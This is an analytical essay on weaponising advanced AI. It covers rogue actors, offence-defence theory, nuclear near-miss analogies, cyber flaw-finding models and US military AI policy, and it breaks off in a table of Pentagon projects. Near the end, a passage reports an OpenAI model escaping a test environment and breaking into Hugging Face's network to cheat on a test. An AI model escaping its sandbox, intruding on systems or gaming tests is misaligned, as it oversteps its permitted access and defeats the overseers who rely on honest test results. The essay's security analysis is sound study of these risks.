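# Weaponising advanced AI: rogue actors, armed forces that favour attack, and the lessons of nuclear near-misses

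## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Weaponising AI means using an AI system to attack people, machines or a state, or to help somebody else do so. Most current worry is about general-purpose AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines it as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one. A model that writes software can also write malicious software, and a model that summarises biology papers for a student will do the same for someone planning a poisoning unless something prevents it. Narrower systems, such as the image recognition that guides a drone in the last seconds of its flight, also matter. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper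 from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, observes that the distinction between general and narrow systems is becoming less clear as general models take over specialised jobs.

### Three claims

People who fear AI weapons tend to make three claims together. Each could be true while the others are false.

The rogue-actor claim is that rogue actors could use advanced AI as a weapon. A rogue actor is a person or group that uses force or sabotage outside lawful state control, such as a criminal gang, an extremist cell, or hackers whom a government backs and then disowns. AI companies take the possibility seriously. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a considerably weaker claim than finding that the models would help, and much of the dispute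 is about the difference.

The offence claim is that defence establishments will build offensive AI because they think attack is the best defence. It predicts what ministries will build and explains why. The explanation is harder to establish, because a ministry might also buy offensive AI to deter a rival, to keep up with one, or because a supplier had it to sell. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 1,300 AI workers called on the United States to slow development and met the reply "What about China?". Those who gave that reply, some of them inside the Trump administration, fear losing a lead that they put at roughly six months. The newspaper found it easy to compare the moment with the start of the Cold War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and was struggling to delay the Soviet bomb. Fear of losing a lead is compatible with a belief that attack is the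 best defence, but does not by itself show that defence establishments hold that belief.

The false-information claim is that, as in the nuclear age, false or missing information could turn such weapons into a catastrophe. A warning system might show missiles that do not exist, or a message that would have calmed a crisis might arrive too late. In spring 2026, US forces made plans to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). AI could create this danger without having any role in launching weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in nuclear command, and in the conventional sensors and intelligence systems around it, may give leaders false confidence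 in what they see.

Anyone making the claim also has to show that the nuclear age is a good guide. Pruet and colleagues think the early Cold War may be the closest historical analogy to the present, and they recall its "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck". But nuclear weapons were expensive, few states had them, and, unlike software, they couldn't be copied onto a laptop.

### Five ways to make a weapon of AI

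In attacks on computer systems, AI finds flaws in software and writes or runs the code that exploits them. For biological and chemical weapons, it gives advice by explaining published science and helping users fix failed procedures. An autonomous weapon, such as a drone, uses AI to select and strike targets without a person deciding on each strike. In intelligence and targeting, AI turns images, messages and reports into assessments and target lists for officers. In deception, AI fakes voices, pictures and text to make people believe something false. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time.

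These uses do not suit everyone equally. Cyberattacks and deception require little more than a computer, so both are open to rogue actors and states alike. Targeting is mostly a matter for armed forces, which have the satellites to supply the data and the missiles to act on it. In biology, advice is easy to get, but it does not supply the equipment, regulated materials or laboratory skill, and experts disagree about how much those obstacles still hold a novice back. Deception also bears directly on the false-information claim, since a faked order or a faked video of troop movements is deliberate false information.

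### Attack, defence and striking first

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. A cheap padlock that takes a thief an hour and expensive tools to break favours the defender. If a shop begins to sell a master key for a pound, the advantage passes to the thief. AI could shift the balance either way. Software that finds flaws helps maintainers mend them and intruders exploit them, and Bengio and colleagues leave open who gains more. They do point to one disadvantage for defenders. Operators of critical systems need to know that a security tool is reliable before they install it, and no standard way of checking AI tools exists, while an attacker can use whatever happens to work. Black (2026) looks at armed forces more broadly in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*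 and argues that military AI could shift the balance, speed the spread of weapons and strengthen non-state groups.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, and the other responds in kind. For example, a householder buys a large guard dog after a nearby burglary. The neighbours, who have small children, now feel less safe and buy a larger dog, though neither household meant to threaten the other. The dilemma is worse when outsiders cannot tell defensive purchases from offensive ones. An AI model that finds software flaws looks the same whether its owner intends to defend or attack.

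A first strike can be pre-emptive or preventive. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. It makes a preventive attack when no strike is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hitting a man in a bar after he draws back his fist, but before his punch lands, is pre-emption. Hitting him because he has started boxing lessons and would win a fight next year is prevention.

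Pre-emption rests on a belief that a rival will attack within minutes or days, while prevention rests on a forecast that a rival will grow stronger over years. A false alarm can set off a pre-emptive attack on a country that was planning nothing, though a telephone call may be enough to stop it. A preventive attack can follow from accurate information, and a call won't help if the rival really is getting stronger. Applied to AI, prevention would mean striking a rival's AI programme before it pulled ahead. Governments have a motive to describe prevention as pre-emption, because an attack is easier to justify when the threat is imminent.

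Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. If two gunmen face each other and whoever draws first will live, both have a reason to draw. Waiting becomes safer if each has armour that lets him survive a shot and return fire. Missile submarines give nuclear states much of this protection, because an enemy cannot find them to destroy them in a first strike.

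### Systems that advise and systems that act

Military AI can advise a human or act itself. Decision support is software that produces assessments, targets or options for a human who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon acts itself, and so does an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. For example, a chatbot acts as an agent when someone gives it a bank card and tells it to arrange a week in Rome, but not when they only ask it for train times.

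An agent's mistake becomes an act unless somebody intervenes in time, whereas a mistake in decision support leads to action only if a person accepts it. The chatbot's mistake about the ship was accepted for a while, but officials then caught it and called off the operation.

People do not always catch a machine's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny, has led drivers to follow their navigation systems into rivers. The Decoder reported that the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets, and that nobody read a note saying one of them was a school. The retired general Jack Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He is right about how a command should behave, but an officer with thousands of entries to approve and little time for each may be deciding in form only, and a system meant to advise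 is then close to acting on its own.

### Who can do what in late 2026

The most capable models belong to a handful of companies, which keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training and runs on) on machines they control. Such models are called "closed". A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the jumps in this ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as among the largest since testing began.

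Armed forces get the same technology through contracts, and the American contracts are the best documented. In July 2025 the Pentagon picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop uses of AI for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). On 31 August 2026 officials announced that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT would join Google's Gemini in the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Eleven days later, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported the first deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

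A contract can also change the model. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) drew on records that his publication, The Intercept, sued to obtain. They showed that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as he reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Refusal is the safeguard that a member of the public encounters when asking a model for help with an attack.

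Armed forces can add their own secret intelligence and weapons to the model, but they may be slow to use the model itself. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well an organisation absorbs it. He compared the problem to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut.

Everybody else can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and whose maker cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. On AISI's tests, the best open-weight model of June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running survey by a research group, put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months in October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3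 in the lead. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May.

The two groups use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap is steadily closing. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April. A lag of about half a year seems a fair working figure for hacking, which is how long defenders have to prepare before similar abilities reach people no company can cut off. Those people already have considerable abilities. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

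Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system, beyond what they could do with other tools such as a search engine. Even a capable model may provide little of it. A home cook can find a hollandaise recipe online, so a chatbot that recites one provides no uplift. It provides some if it looks at a photograph of the curdled sauce and explains how to rescue it. A professional chef would gain less from that help, though they might work faster. Researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or experts.

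### What each kind of evidence can show

A strategic theory or formal mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and the missile submarines the United States is now building might become detectable long before they wear out. This alarming conclusion follows from the tenfold speed-up, which they present as a supposition.

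A ministry writes official documents for others to read, and its contracts show what it asked for. The records Biddle obtained are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses requests, but they are no evidence that anyone has planned an attack with one.

A trial measures one task, under conditions that researchers chose. In an uplift study, one group attempts the task with an AI model and another with, for example, only the internet, and the researchers compare the results. The law bars them from setting volunteers to work on a real weapon, so they substitute something harmless, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and must judge how far the result applies to weapons. AISI's hacking tests also differ from real attacks, because the simulated networks have no defenders who fight back and no penalty for triggering an alarm. A score can be too high because the model saw the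 test questions in training, or too low because the testers failed to draw out what it could do. One result may also be a poor guide to the next. Bengio and colleagues cite a system that finished in the top 3 per cent of a 2025 hacking contest at high-school level but solved nothing in a professional one.

A single incident shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its account came from four anonymous sources and that US Central Command did not immediately comment. If the sources are right, a chatbot's mistake can get past an analyst and lead to preparations to intercept a ship at sea. Outsiders don't know how many similar mistakes analysts have caught. Records of criminal misuse are also incomplete, because an AI company can see what customers do on its own servers but not what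 someone does with an open-weight model on a home computer. A rise in reported attacks may mean only that defenders have become better at noticing them.

Evidence from war shows how a weapon performs against an enemy who resists, though many accounts come from a government or supplier with a stake in how the weapon looks. Nuclear near-misses, events that could have led to an attack or a war but did not, show how real officers behaved with real weapons. However, they all come from a history without a nuclear war between rivals, and historians cannot rerun it to see how close each one came. Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis hundreds of times, but nobody dies in it and human players know that. A signed agreement shows what rivals would accept when they signed it.

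The date of evidence about AI matters as much as its kind. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody had reported a cyberattack that AI carried out alone from start to finish, but they used work published before December 2025, so they are describing the models of 2025. The jumps in hacking ability that AISI recorded came in April 2026.

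## Theory: when attacking first pays, and how AI could change that

Two states that both prefer peace can still go to war because each fears that the other is about to attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how strong that fear must be before a rational state would attack. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and reprinted it in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition; first published 1960).

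His example is a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave. Either may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

### When waiting costs more than striking

Suppose a state suffers 100 units of harm if it waits and its rival launches a surprise attack. If it strikes first, it suffers 30 units from retaliation and the war that follows, whether or not its rival was going to attack. If it waits and no attack comes, it suffers none. The expected harm from waiting is then 100 multiplied by the chance of an attack, so striking first brings less expected harm once that chance exceeds 0.30.

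Schelling expressed the rule as a comparison of two mistakes. In this example, the state loses 30 if it attacks a harmless rival. If it waits and the rival attacks, it loses 70 more than if it had struck first. The state should strike when the odds of an attack are higher than 30 to 70, which is again a chance of 0.30.

Now suppose that new weapons reduce the loss from striking first to 10, perhaps because they can destroy more of the rival's missiles on the ground. The threshold falls to 0.10, so the state needs much less evidence to start a war, even though it is no more aggressive than before.

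Much of that evidence comes from warning systems, which make errors. Suppose an alarm detects 95 per cent of real attacks and also sounds on 5 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. Before it sounds, the state puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent. In 10,000 such occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the alarm would detect 95 of them. It would also sound on 495 of the 9,900 occasions without an attack. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, would be real. After an alarm, a state with a threshold of 0.30 would wait, but one with a threshold of 0.10 would strike, and about five times in six it would hit a rival that was not attacking.

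If a crisis has already raised the first estimate from 1 to 3 per cent, the same alarm lifts it to 37 per cent, and even the more cautious state strikes. A second alarm would raise the original 16 per cent to about 78 per cent, but only if it is independent of the first. If both alarms draw on one faulty satellite, or both rely on AI models with the same flaw, the second adds little, and officers who treat it as confirmation will be far too confident.

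Better warning can also make a mistaken strike more likely. If AI cuts false alarms from 5 per cent of quiet occasions to 1 per cent, an alarm is right about half the time, which is enough for a state with a threshold of 0.30 to strike. That state used to ignore every alarm, so it never struck by mistake. It now acts on every alarm, including 99 false ones in 10,000 occasions. It also gets usable warning of 95 real attacks, so the improvement may still be worth having, but the state has to decide in advance what it will allow an alarm to trigger.

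### How fear spreads between rivals

Schelling found that fear of attack does not feed on itself between two players who calculate, although it seems natural that it should ("he thinks we will attack, so he will, so we must"). He gave each side 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, minus 0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attacked at once. He then added a chance, known to both, that each side would attack irrationally or by accident. When that chance was 20 per cent on both sides, both waited, because waiting had an expected value of 0.64 and attacking 0.4. At 80 per cent, both attacked, because the expected value of waiting fell to 0.04 and that of attacking to 0.1.

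With these payoffs, the switch comes at 50 per cent. As long as both sides are below that, each can see that the other has no reason to strike in self-defence, so neither has to worry about the other's fears. If one side goes even slightly above it, its rival has a reason to strike. The first side knows this, so both attack.

Fear does build up when it makes mistakes more likely. The householder's nerves make his trigger finger less steady. The burglar notices, and his own finger becomes less steady too. A warning system can have the same effect even if nobody loses their nerve. For a given budget, a system tuned to miss fewer bombers will mistake more seagulls for bombers. A state that grows more afraid of attack will tune its system this way, which makes it more likely to attack by accident. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

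Whether the process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each answers a one-point rise in the other's risk with half a point of its own, an initial rise of one point grows to about 1.3 and stops. If each answers with nine-tenths of a point, it grows to more than 5. If each answers with a full point or more, the rise continues without limit in the model. Software that retunes itself every hour would leave people much less time to notice a spiral than a committee that meets twice a year would, even if it reacted no more strongly.

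Schelling's remedies follow from the arithmetic. If submarines or hardened bases halve the loss from a surprise attack, from 100 to 50, the threshold in the first example doubles to 0.60. In a magazine article, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called a force that can survive an attack perhaps the most important need. He also wrote that a state may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the rivals to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business.

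AI could undermine the first remedy if it made submarines easy to find, as Pruet and colleagues supposed. In *Swords and Shields*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the drone warfare specialist Zachary Kallenborn doubts that this would be simple. An attacker would have to manage an enormous network of sensors, interpret their data and then hit the submarines. The attacker would also need to be nearly certain of destroying every submarine, since a single survivor can destroy many cities.

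The model treats each government as a single player with a fixed table of payoffs, and Schelling acknowledged that real governments are not like that. He wrote that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room and which studies happen to be finished. No government knows whether its own threshold is 0.30 or 0.10, so the model can be used to judge whether a new weapon strengthens or weakens the case for attacking first, but not to judge how close anyone is to war.

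### Four possible worlds

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked which kinds of weapon make states afraid of each other. He separated two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar spent on attack. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. Nuclear missiles show how the answers can differ. No defence can stop a large missile attack at an affordable price, yet neither side gains by going first if both could still retaliate.

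Jervis also asked whether an observer can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Forts are defensive because an army can't use them to invade. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder for invaders to use their trains in Russia and for Russia to use its own trains in an invasion. Tanks are harder to classify, because an army can use them to break through a line or to cut off an enemy that has broken through. Combining Jervis's two distinctions gives four possible worlds.

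| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons for attack and defence look alike | The most dangerous world. States that want only safety buy the same arms as aggressors, and each is tempted to strike first. | A milder security dilemma. A state can offset a rival's build-up by spending less than the rival did. |
| Weapons for attack and defence look different | No security dilemma, but conquest is possible. Aggressors give warning by what they buy. | The safest world. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

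Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the world in which weapons look alike but defence has the advantage.

Software that finds flaws in other software belongs in the upper row, since it looks the same whoever owns it. Owners differ only in what they do with the flaws they find. A bank repairs them, while a foreign intelligence agency may keep them secret. A state could let a rival watch its repairs, but it has no good way to prove that it isn't keeping other flaws secret.

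Autonomous weapons fall in every part of the table because, as Kallenborn points out, armed forces can add autonomy to almost any weapon. Sea mines and the automatic guns that shoot down missiles near a ship mostly protect what is close to them, while drones that circle until they detect a radar and then dive on it are mainly for attack. Kallenborn expects defensive machines to be cheaper, since they need not travel and can be built for ground their owners know. Defenders can also alter that ground to confuse an attacker's sensors. Even without such interference, the Uran-9, an unmanned combat vehicle that Russia sent to Syria, struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away. On the other hand, swarms of cheap drones may overwhelm air defences, and a government may find it easier to start a war if it risks fewer of its own soldiers.

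AI as a whole therefore can't be placed in the table. Flaw-finding software, the case that matters most to rogue actors, clearly belongs in one row, but its column is disputed.

### The cult of the offensive

States act on what they believe about attack and defence, and they can be badly wrong. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, argued that such an error was a principal cause of the war of 1914. Machine guns, barbed wire, quick-firing rifles and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, but Europe's generals increasingly believed that the attacker had the advantage. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised Germany's war plan, declared, "Attack is the best defense". Some officers even wanted Belgium to attack, so that its neighbours would not ignore it.

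The American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had already shown that entrenched men could inflict heavy losses on men attacking in the open, but European armies largely overlooked these lessons. Some of their reasoning was remarkably poor. Ferdinand Foch, later a marshal of France, tried to prove mathematically that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everybody fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everybody fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

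Foch counted the bullets fired and ignored how many would hit. Suppose that one shot in a hundred hits a man crossing open ground, that one in a thousand hits a man in a trench, and that the crossing takes ten minutes. The attackers lose about 100 men on the way if everybody fires once a minute, and more than 900 if everybody fires ten times a minute.

Other arguments for attacking did not depend on firepower. British and French officers held that attacking raises morale and that morale wins battles. Many Germans thought that smaller states would side with a rising power instead of joining against it, which would make each conquest easier than the last. Popular writers compared nations to species that must grow or die. Van Evera noted that this comparison assumes attack is easy, because a state that can defend itself does not need to grow to survive.

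The belief that attack has the advantage is dangerous even when it is false. It makes expansion seem easier and neighbours seem more threatening. A small lead in mobilising seems decisive, so states hurry to move first and hide their plans, which damages diplomacy. Preventive war also becomes more appealing, because a temporary military advantage seems worth using before it disappears.

It is less clear why the belief in attackers' dominance took hold. In a 1998 article, Van Evera wrote that this dominance is "more often imagined than real" but admitted that the causes of the illusion are obscure. That makes it hard to say whether today's defence ministries are likely to repeat the mistake with AI. They also have no war between two states using AI agents at full scale to study, whereas a general in 1910 could study recent wars between armies with modern rifles.

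### The critics

Keir Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejected this account of 1914. He argued that German leaders understood what modern war would be like and did not rely on a bold plan for quick victory. He also argued that they neither lost control of events nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, offence-defence theory loses its best-known example, because Germany would have chosen war knowing what it would involve. His argument is about Germany, so the French and British quotations that Van Evera collected are still evidence of what officers in those countries believed. But Germany's decisions were central to the outbreak of war, so losing the German case would weaken the theory considerably. At the least, 1914 is too disputed to serve as proof that a mistaken faith in attack causes wars.

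Critics also complain that nobody can measure the balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. At a ratio of three, an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender. They thought critics had exaggerated the difficulty of estimating this ratio. The dispute continued in *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998), an exchange of letters in which three scholars attacked the theory and three defended it.

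The offence-defence balance is hard to pin down partly because it can include so much. Van Evera counted military technology and doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances. A balance this broad can explain almost any war after the fact but is hard to calculate beforehand. The political scientist Stephen Biddle (not the Intercept journalist) criticised the theory on different grounds, arguing that how an army uses its forces, including how well it disperses, takes cover and combines its arms, matters more than the technology of the age. If he is right, two armies with the same drones could face quite different balances.

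The balance between attack and defence is even harder to measure in cyberspace. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a survey of the literature, Andrew Lohn (2025) notes that estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. He also finds that writers use "balance" to mean different things, including spending, damage, the power to coerce a government and inconvenience. Some of the burdens of defence, such as having to remember dozens of passwords, don't appear in security budgets.

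Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and asked how AI might alter each. Attackers, for example, need only one success and choose when to strike, while defenders design the network, can watch everything inside it, and can put several barriers in the way. He concluded that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that no single answer applies to the whole field.

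Rebecca Slayton gave a reason for this in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2017). She argued that the balance depends mainly on the skill and organisation of the people on each side, so it exists only between a particular attacker and a particular defender. A well-run bank may be much harder for a gang to attack than a neglected town hall that uses the same software. Much of the modelling of AI and cyberattack depends on these differences in skill and organisation, even where the formulas leave them out.

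### Ten flaws and two searchers

AI makes it easier for everyone to look for software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that, in simple models of ground invasion and of cyberattacks that exploit such flaws, growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

For example, suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, so the expected number of usable flaws is 10p(1 − p). When both search badly and p is 0.1, the expected number is 0.9. It rises to 2.5 when p is 0.5, because the attacker finds half the flaws on average and the defender still misses half of those. It falls back to 0.9 when p is 0.9, because the defender misses few flaws.

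Even at the good end of this curve, the defender is not very safe, because an attacker may need only one usable flaw. At p = 0.9, the chance that at least one remains is still 61 per cent. Both sides would have to reach p = 0.99 to bring it below 10 per cent.

The example also assumes that the program stays the same. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that real systems gain new features, new code from suppliers and new employees, each of which can give an attacker an opening, and that a repair can introduce a new flaw. Their main objection is that the argument assumes defenders will respond. Large technology companies do, but most firms, which Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", don't. They cite British government figures from 2025 showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks,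 and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication.

These firms have survived partly because there were fewer skilled criminals than vulnerable companies, so a firm could neglect its security and reasonably hope to escape notice. If AI does the skilled work, firms will lose that protection.

Slow repair can remove the later stage in which better searching favours defenders. If defenders fix only 5 per cent of the flaws they find, then at p = 0.9 the attacker has 8.6 usable flaws out of ten, compared with 0.9 if defenders fix every flaw they find. At the 5 per cent repair rate, better searching by both sides always helps the attacker. For it ever to help defenders in this example, they must repair more than half of the flaws they find.

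Five per cent is a plausible figure. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In November 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4 per cent. Some of the reports may have been too recent to have been dealt with, so the final share should be higher, but it would have to be more than ten times higher to reach one half.

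Publishing a repair does not end the danger either, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, which shows how easy this has become. The relevant p for a defender is therefore the chance that a repair reaches users' machines in time, which depends on managers and maintainers at least as much as on AI.

### Layers of defence and shared warnings

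Few organisations rely on one barrier. In a second paper, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Lohn modelled a target with n layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and alarms for unusual behaviour. Each layer fails against a given attempt with probability p. The attacker makes N attempts, each different enough to count as a fresh try. The chance L that at least one gets through every layer is

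L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

The term pⁿ is the chance that one attempt beats all the layers. It shrinks very quickly as layers are added, which gives the defender their advantage. With ten weak layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time, the risk from five attempts is about one in a thousand. If AI allows a million times as many attempts, or five million, the defender can keep the risk about the same by slightly less than tripling the number of layers, to 27.

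This result holds only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator's stolen password opens six of them, they count as one. The result also assumes that attackers learn nothing from earlier attempts, and Lohn examined what happens if they do. In the extreme case, each layer stops the first attempt and is permanently broken by the second, so ten layers last for only twenty attempts. The defender then has to rely on detecting the attack. Lohn's example has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through undetected is below 5 per cent. Doubling either the number of layers or the chance of detection reduces it to roughly one in a hundred million.

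In this model, speed changes an intrusion's chance of success only if one side gains more of it than the other. If AI makes attackers and defenders both ten times faster, each intrusion is as likely to succeed as before, although attackers can fit more attempts into a week. With 15 layers, and a defender who normally detects an intruder in the time it takes to break one layer, each attempt has about a 3 in ten million chance of success. If only the attacker speeds up, and breaks each layer in half the time, that chance rises to about 6 in ten thousand.

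James Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, is less optimistic about the benefits of extra defence. In Lohn's formula, a layer of defence stays just as strong after an attacker has studied it. Bono assumes that attackers can direct their AI against whatever the defender has installed, which takes away some of the value of each unit of defence. He calls this loss the adversarial discount. Deploying more defences also gives attackers more to learn to evade.

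Bono also gives the defender many places to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, with a fixed capacity to process warnings from all of them. When that capacity is spread evenly, the ratio that describes the start of the arms race is

R = αN / (δs[1 + γ(N − 1)])

Here N is the number of places, α is how much AI adds to attack, δ is how well the defender's AI works, and s is the breadth of the warning signals it can use. γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a warning in one place helps detection in the others. If R is below 1, an extra unit of defensive AI lowers the chance of a breach by more than an extra unit of offensive AI raises it. If R is above 1, the extra unit of offensive AI has the larger effect.

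Suppose the defender is comfortably ahead when protecting a single place, with R = 0.5. With 100 places and no sharing of warnings, R rises to 50. If all the places share warnings perfectly, R stays at 0.5 however many there are. Even modest sharing (γ = 0.1) cuts R from 50 to 4.6, but the defender needs γ of about one half to get R below 1.

A company can connect its own alarms, but to spot a campaign against many companies it also needs warnings from the others. Each company bears the burden of sharing its warnings, while all of them benefit. Bono therefore expects companies to share too little and to overspend on private defences, some of which only divert attackers to other companies. He says this economic argument goes beyond what he has proved. He also notes that when attackers corrupt a supplier's software, customers install the corrupted version automatically, so shared warnings help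 only against what the intruders do next.

Lohn and Bono disagree about how well defences keep their strength, but in both models a defender's chances depend heavily on noticing intruders. Neither fitted a model to records of real attacks, so we can use their formulas to see what to improve, but not to tell whether attackers or defenders are winning.

### How long attackers might stay ahead

In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) accepted that AI had so far helped cyber defenders on balance, but gave three reasons this might change. The best models are becoming expensive to run, so a defender may be unable to afford them everywhere, while an attacker pays to use them on only one chosen spot. AI may come to carry out whole attacks without people, so fast that officials have little chance to calm a crisis. AI also remains unreliable,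 which is a bigger problem for a hospital that must keep its machines working than for an attacker who doesn't care what else breaks. CNAS added that policy can influence the outcome.

By contrast, Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects AI to give defenders a lasting advantage in cyber conflict, after a short period in which attackers exploit organisations that are slow to adopt it. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he argues that AI is good at the fast pattern recognition that defence requires but weak at the creativity and deception that attack requires.

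Maschmeyer's main example is an incident in 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. The model performed 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face detected it almost at once with help from its own AI agents. Maschmeyer takes this as a sign that automated attacks are easy to detect. But this is one case, the model did get in, and it had less need for stealth than a spy service would because it was only looking for test answers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, and the company had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

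For large organisations with good data and capable staff, Maschmeyer's forecast seems the more plausible of the two. CNAS's argument about cost applies least to them, and his argument about detection fits what Lohn and Bono found to be important. For everybody else, the period he calls "short" could be long, because it ends only when slow organisations catch up, and the flaw-repair figures suggest that many are far from doing so. Another jump in hacking ability like those of April 2026 could also start a new period before the previous one ends.

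Even a lasting advantage for cyber attackers would not mean that states gain by striking first, which is Jervis's question about timing. Van Evera held that the incentive to move first depends on how secretly a state can act, how far its surprise shifts the balance of forces, and how much that shift is worth. States can easily act in secret in cyberspace, but it is much less certain that a surprise attack there would shift the balance. Lohn reports that many scholars consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible. An attack that leaves the enemy's missiles intact also invites retaliation.

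Better defence could make a crisis worse. A secret flaw in a rival's air-defence network is useful only until the rival finds and repairs it. If AI shortens that time from years to weeks, a government that knows of such a flaw has more reason to exploit it early in a crisis.

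## What defence ministries say: the case for offence in their own documents

Before 1914, Schlieffen could say openly that attack was the best defence. Defence ministries now seldom say this so plainly, but the United States issued two documents in early 2026 that together contain most of the case for offence. One is a memorandum on military AI, mainly about speed. The other is a strategy for cyberspace, in which the government promises to defeat hackers before they get in.

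### The memorandum of January 2026

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January, committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). "Department of War" is President Trump's name for the Department of Defense, whose legal name only Congress can change. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, described military AI as a race that the United States was leading, but named no rival. He began with seven projects.

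| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms look for new ways of fighting with AI and against it. |
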